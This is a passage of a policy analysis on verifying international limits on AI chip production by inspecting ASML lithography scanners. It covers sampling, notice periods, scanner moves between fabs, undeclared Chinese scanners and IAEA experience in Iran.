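The exceptions are scanners that have left ASML's factory but not yet started production. If a new EUV scanner spends six months in this stage and a DUV scanner two months, then at ASML's 2025 sales rate about 24 EUV and 47 DUV scanners would be in it at any time. Together they make up only about 1% of ASML's machines in the field, but the share is much higher for EUV. Shilov (2026), in *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*, gives 314 EUV scanners in operation, so there would be one in this stage for every 13 in operation.

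Inspectors cannot ignore scanners that are still in crates, since a violator needs only one EUV scanner. These scanners are hard to check because counting the crates does not show whether they contain a complete machine. Inspectors could seal the crates at the factory, check the seals on arrival, and return later to watch the assembled scanner print a wafer.

An owner who had diverted a scanner could also declare that it was in transit, in storage or awaiting repair, and leave it in that category for years. The agreement would have to limit how long a scanner can stay in these categories and require an address for each scanner in them. Because few scanners fall into these categories, inspectors could check all of them instead of a sample.

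The list of scanners should also include retired ones. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in an interview on the website AIChief that the company tracks every EUV scanner in use and that the others came back to it for dismantling. Old DUV scanners are easier to lose track of. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), international banks regularly auction older chipmaking equipment, auctions in China sold older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025, and buyers sometimes use chains of intermediary companies to hide who they are. If owners could remove a scanner from the list by calling it scrap, a violator would remove a working scanner that way. Inspectors should delete an entry only after they have seen someone destroy the parts that are hardest to replace, such as the optics.

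### Could owners commit themselves before the selection?

A mailbox would need to record far fewer events for scanners than for fuel. The Westinghouse plant alone generated about 15 events a day, while ASML's 2025 sales amount to less than one new scanner a day worldwide.

Owners would have to report each move before the scanner leaves. If they could report it afterwards, a violator could wait to see which scanners the inspectors selected. The violator would then file a late notice, claiming that the missing scanner was on its way to another fab, only if that scanner had been selected.

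Declarations of output need more frequent entries. Suppose a fab reports its exposures once a month and, on the third, prints wafers it doesn't plan to declare. If inspectors come on the tenth and read the counters, the fab can still add those exposures to its report as test wafers. With daily reports, it would have to decide by the end of the third whether to declare them, before it knew about the visit.

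Fabs may object that daily figures would show competitors how much they make and for whom. They could instead submit a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the full record. If the fab adds random data to the record first, nobody can find the record by guessing, and the hash reveals nothing useful by itself. When inspectors select a scanner and a date, the fab hands over the record, including the random data, and the inspectors recalculate the hash. If it matches, nobody has changed the record since the fab submitted the hash.

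### How long does it take to move a scanner?

To move a scanner, the owner has to disconnect it, take it apart, pack and transport it, rebuild it in another clean room and adjust it. Staff then requalify it by printing test wafers until the patterns are accurate enough for production.

ASML's most advanced EUV scanners are about the size of a school bus and weigh 180 tonnes. Patel estimates that delivery takes many months, but that estimate covers new machines, which ASML's own staff install. A violator moving a scanner would also have to remove it from a working fab. Figures for DUV scanners are harder to find, but these scanners are smaller than EUV scanners, so moving one should take less time.

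The calculations here assume that the fastest possible move takes four months for an EUV scanner and one month for an immersion scanner. As with residence times for fuel assemblies, the extreme case matters more than the average.

An owner trying to fool an inspector can skip some of these steps if the inspector only looks at the scanner and reads its serial number. The owner can then put the machine back in place without connecting or adjusting it, which might take days once the crates arrive. If the inspector asks for a test print, the scanner has to work, so the owner needs the full time.

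### What would short notice add?

The table compares a week's notice with two hours' notice for a case where inspectors select the affected scanner, ask for a test print and don't read any counters. The times are assumptions.

| Violation | Time the owner needs to hide it | A week's notice | Two hours' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner missing | Four months | Detected | Detected |
| Immersion scanner missing | One month | Detected | Detected |
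| Modules missing, but kept nearby | A few days | Hidden | Detected |
| Undeclared wafers in production | A few hours | Hidden | Perhaps detected |

A week's notice is as good as two hours' for detecting missing scanners. It would also be easier to agree on and would give inspectors time to get visas and clean-room training. Fuel plants need shorter notice because an assembly can leave on a lorry the day it is packed.

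Short notice doesn't help against a dummy prepared in advance, because a careful violator would install it as soon as the real scanner left. Short notice does help if the owner has removed modules from a scanner to keep a hidden one running nearby, because two hours is too little time to put them back.

Undeclared production leaves evidence even after a quick shutdown, because a fab can stop exposing undeclared wafers within hours but cannot finish them in that time. At the yields assumed for EUV, 100,000 accelerators take about 3,100 wafers. If the fab spreads them over a year and each wafer takes three months to process, about 780 are in the building at any time, enough to fill 31 of the 25-wafer carriers used to move wafers around a fab.

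Inspectors could sample the carriers as they would fuel assemblies. Suppose the fab has 4,000 carriers in process, holding 100,000 wafers. Inspectors would need to open 89 carriers for a 50% chance of finding at least one undeclared carrier, and 287 for a 90% chance, by the IAEA's formula. If the fab had declared only phone processors, inspectors could recognise wafers of AI chips because an AI die of 800 mm² is several times larger. If the fab also made declared AI chips, inspectors would have to compare numbers or designs.

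Surprise matters here because a person can lift a carrier, and staff with a week's warning could take all 31 out of the building. With two hours' warning they could still move some, so inspectors would want to freeze the fab's record of carrier positions as soon as they arrive. Sealed counters on the scanners would be a useful backup, because their counts would still include exposures of any wafers that staff had removed.

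### Can one scanner pass for two?

Suppose a state has secretly moved one EUV scanner from fab B to a hidden fab. Inspectors visit fab A in January and count 20 scanners, as declared. After they leave, the owner moves one of those scanners to fab B to replace the missing one and has it running before inspectors arrive there in June. Both fabs pass inspection, although together they have one scanner fewer than declared.

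Nuclear inspectors counter this kind of borrowing by checking related plants at nearly the same time. Scanner checks can fall on different days, as long as they all end before the owner can finish moving a scanner.

Suppose 20 fabs hold all the EUV scanners and a team needs a week to inspect each fab. One team would take 20 weeks, which is longer than the four months assumed for moving a scanner, so the owner could move one from the first fab to fill a gap in the last. Two teams would finish in ten weeks, before a scanner could be moved. In a country with 20 fabs that use immersion scanners, inspectors would have to finish within a month, which would take five teams.

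Such a round would also be less disruptive than a simultaneous inventory at nuclear plants. Scanners can keep printing while an inspector reads their serial numbers, and only those selected for a closer test would have to stop.

Where there are too few teams, inspectors could make it hard to pass one scanner off as another. They could attach a numbered seal that breaks if someone moves the scanner, and keep its test print, because every scanner distorts patterns slightly differently. Adjustments and new parts can change those distortions, so researchers would have to find out how reliably a print identifies a scanner. A few random return visits would also help, because an owner who has lent a scanner to another fab can't show it at the first one.

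### What if the declaration is simply wrong?

A single defect in the sample counts as detection, so inspectors need a careful procedure for following up on innocent mistakes like those in the Westinghouse records.

Suppose that 25 entries for the model fleet (0.5%) are wrong, perhaps because an owner mistyped a serial number or sold a machine without updating the list. A sample of 1,029 scanners would include about five of them on average and have a 99.7% chance of including at least one. Nearly every round of inspections would therefore start with an apparent violation. Even if only one entry were wrong, a fifth of samples would include it.

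Inspectors would first compare the discrepancy with records from before the visit, such as earlier mailbox entries, shipping papers and ASML's service history. If these don't explain it, they could give the owner ten days to show them the scanner, wherever it is, and print a test pattern with it. An honest owner who forgot to report a move could do this, but a violator couldn't bring back even an immersion scanner in time if doing so takes at least a month, as assumed.

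If the deadline passes, inspectors should count every scanner in the fab and draw a larger sample from the same owner or country. Counting the rest of the fab takes little extra work because the inspectors are already there.

If this procedure cleared up 95% of innocent discrepancies and the list had 25 wrong entries, about one round in four would still end with an unexplained case at an honest fab. The parties could make such cases less frequent by correcting the list, without penalties, before the first formal round. They should also limit how often an owner can blame a discrepancy on a late update, or a violator will do so every time.

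### Scanners that are not on the list

A violator can take a declared scanner or obtain one that was never on the list, and would choose whichever is less likely to be detected. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of noticing that a declared scanner is gone, but only a 20% chance of finding an undeclared one by other means. A violator who can get either will use the undeclared one, so the overall chance of detection is 20%, and sampling more declared scanners would not raise it.

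#### The alleged EUV scanner in China

*ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes a June 2026 dispute that Bloomberg first reported. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told senior ASML executives in several meetings that Washington believed an EUV scanner could be operating in China, where none should be. ASML replied that it "has never shipped an EUV machine to China", nor any part specially designed for one. It argued that nobody could move such a large machine unnoticed, or run it without ASML's knowledge, because it needs constant servicing.

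The US has not published any evidence. Its commerce department did not answer Bloomberg's repeated questions about proof, and officials who accused ASML of acting in bad faith would not provide any either. The Dutch foreign ministry told Reuters that it enforces its export rules very strictly (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*).

ASML cannot prove that there is no EUV scanner in China, but inspectors could test the claim by accounting for the scanners elsewhere. Shilov's figures add up to 340 scanners, 314 in operation and 26 retired. If inspectors saw all 314 at work and confirmed that ASML had dismantled the other 26, no complete scanner from ASML's records could be in China. Inspectors would not need to enter China, since ASML has never sold an EUV scanner to a customer there, but they would need access to ASML's production records and to fabs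 in places such as Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. ASML's assurance that it tracks every scanner is plausible, but it cannot replace this count because ASML is the party under suspicion.

A complete count would still leave two possibilities: a scanner that someone built from spare parts, and one that China made itself.

#### Home-built scanners

China is working on its own EUV scanner. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025. The prototype filled nearly an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

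The project shows how far a state can go to keep a machine off any list. Some of the engineers worked under false names, and nobody outside the compound was supposed to know what they were building. The team took parts from older ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand. The project also weakens ASML's argument about servicing, since people who can build a prototype may be able to maintain a scanner without the company's help.

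Still, the prototype is a long way from commercial production. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) describes a newer light source from the Chinese startup Langdao Silex, which promises to commercialise it within three to five years. Its reported performance falls far short of what fabs need, and experts doubt that China can develop a viable EUV scanner within a decade. A light source is also only one part of a scanner, and Reuters' sources named optics as the main reason the Shenzhen prototype lags behind ASML.

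Immersion scanners are the more immediate problem. Sterling reports in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, leads an effort to mass-produce them, with five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. These 25 scanners would hardly affect the world total, but if they were as productive as ASML's in the central case, they could print 3.5 million H100-equivalents a year. At a tenth of that productivity, they could still print 350,000, more than three times the main goal quantity. China could declare them like any other scanner, but if it didn't, ASML's records would not reveal the omission.

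Tracking the serial numbers of optics, as well as those of complete scanners, could give inspectors some warning that parts are being diverted. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) retells a Financial Times report about an advanced DUV scanner that another Chinese company, Yuliangsheng, helped to develop and that SMIC and Huawei are testing. The scanner uses projection lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so somebody obtained the lenses outside the official route. Tracking optics would stop working once China could make good enough optics of its own.

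#### Looking beyond the list

Inspectors can get some information about undeclared scanners from the visits they already make. They can walk through the whole clean room, write down every scanner they see and check that each one is on the list, rather than only looking for the listed scanners. If they visit half the fabs, they have a 50% chance of finding an undeclared scanner in a declared fab, provided the fab opens every room. The IAEA makes a similar check when it compares a nuclear facility with its declared design.

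Inspectors could extend this to new machines by counting scanners as they leave every maker's factories, including those in China. A state that wanted to build scanners secretly would then need a secret scanner factory as well as a secret fab.

To find undeclared buildings, inspectors would depend on intelligence, satellite images, records of parts purchases and reports from staff. The probability that these methods would succeed is hard to estimate. Reuters revealed the Shenzhen prototype most of a year after it was completed, though intelligence agencies may have known sooner. In the central case, an undeclared immersion scanner that ran undetected for most of a year would have printed about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

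### What happens when a state refuses entry?

The IAEA has had this problem in Iran since Israel began attacking the country's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and later withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation in July, but the two sides agreed in September on procedures for resuming inspections. The IAEA then announced 11 inspections at undamaged facilities, but Iran at first allowed only the one at a research reactor in Tehran. In October, the IAEA complained that it had given 14 days' notice, so these were not meant to be surprise inspections.

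By 12 November 2025, inspectors had been able to visit seven of the 22 facilities that Iran had declared, but none of the seven damaged facilities that had held declared nuclear material. A random draw of seven from the 22 would have had a 96% chance of including at least one of those damaged facilities. The visits therefore supported conclusions about the places visited, but not about Iran as a whole.

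Inspectors could not check the most important material. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the attacks began. That is about ten significant quantities, and the agency aims to detect the diversion of even one within a month. It reported losing "continuity of knowledge" about the stocks at the damaged sites, meaning it could no longer connect what it had last verified with what was there.

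Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes how inspectors still had no access to the facilities that Israel and the United States had bombed a year earlier, in June 2025. They also did not know the location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the attacks began. The IAEA had planned to inspect it the next day. The plant is on the list of declared facilities, but inspectors cannot select it for a visit.

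Iran told the IAEA in November 2026 that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat of attack, but it also reaffirmed its commitment to resume full safeguards when conditions allow (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). The threat was real, since attackers hit nuclear facilities again in the war that began on 28 February 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). Chipmaking states might have the same worry, because a list of every scanner's exact position would also help an attacker.

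For scanners, even a few refusals could ruin a sample. Suppose inspectors draw 125 of the model fleet's 250 fabs at random, which gives them a 50% chance of visiting the one where a scanner is missing. The state then refuses entry to five of the 125. If inspectors report only on the other 120, their chance of detection falls to zero, because a violator will refuse entry to the fab with the missing scanner whenever it is drawn. The chance would be 48% if the refusals were random. Replacing the five with other fabs does not help.

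An agreement should therefore count a refused visit as a failed one until inspectors get in. It could allow delays for accidents or security threats, but only ones too short for the owner to bring a scanner back. Other governments would then at least see the refusal and have to decide how to respond. The case of Iran shows that access can stay blocked for more than a year even when other governments know of the refusal.

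Once inspectors return, they can count the scanners again and notice any that are still missing as easily as before. They will find it harder to establish what the scanners printed in the meantime. In the 17 months from June 2025 to November 2026, a single EUV scanner could have printed 1.3 million H100-equivalents in the central case. Counters that inspectors had sealed before the gap would show how much each scanner had printed, if the seals were still intact.
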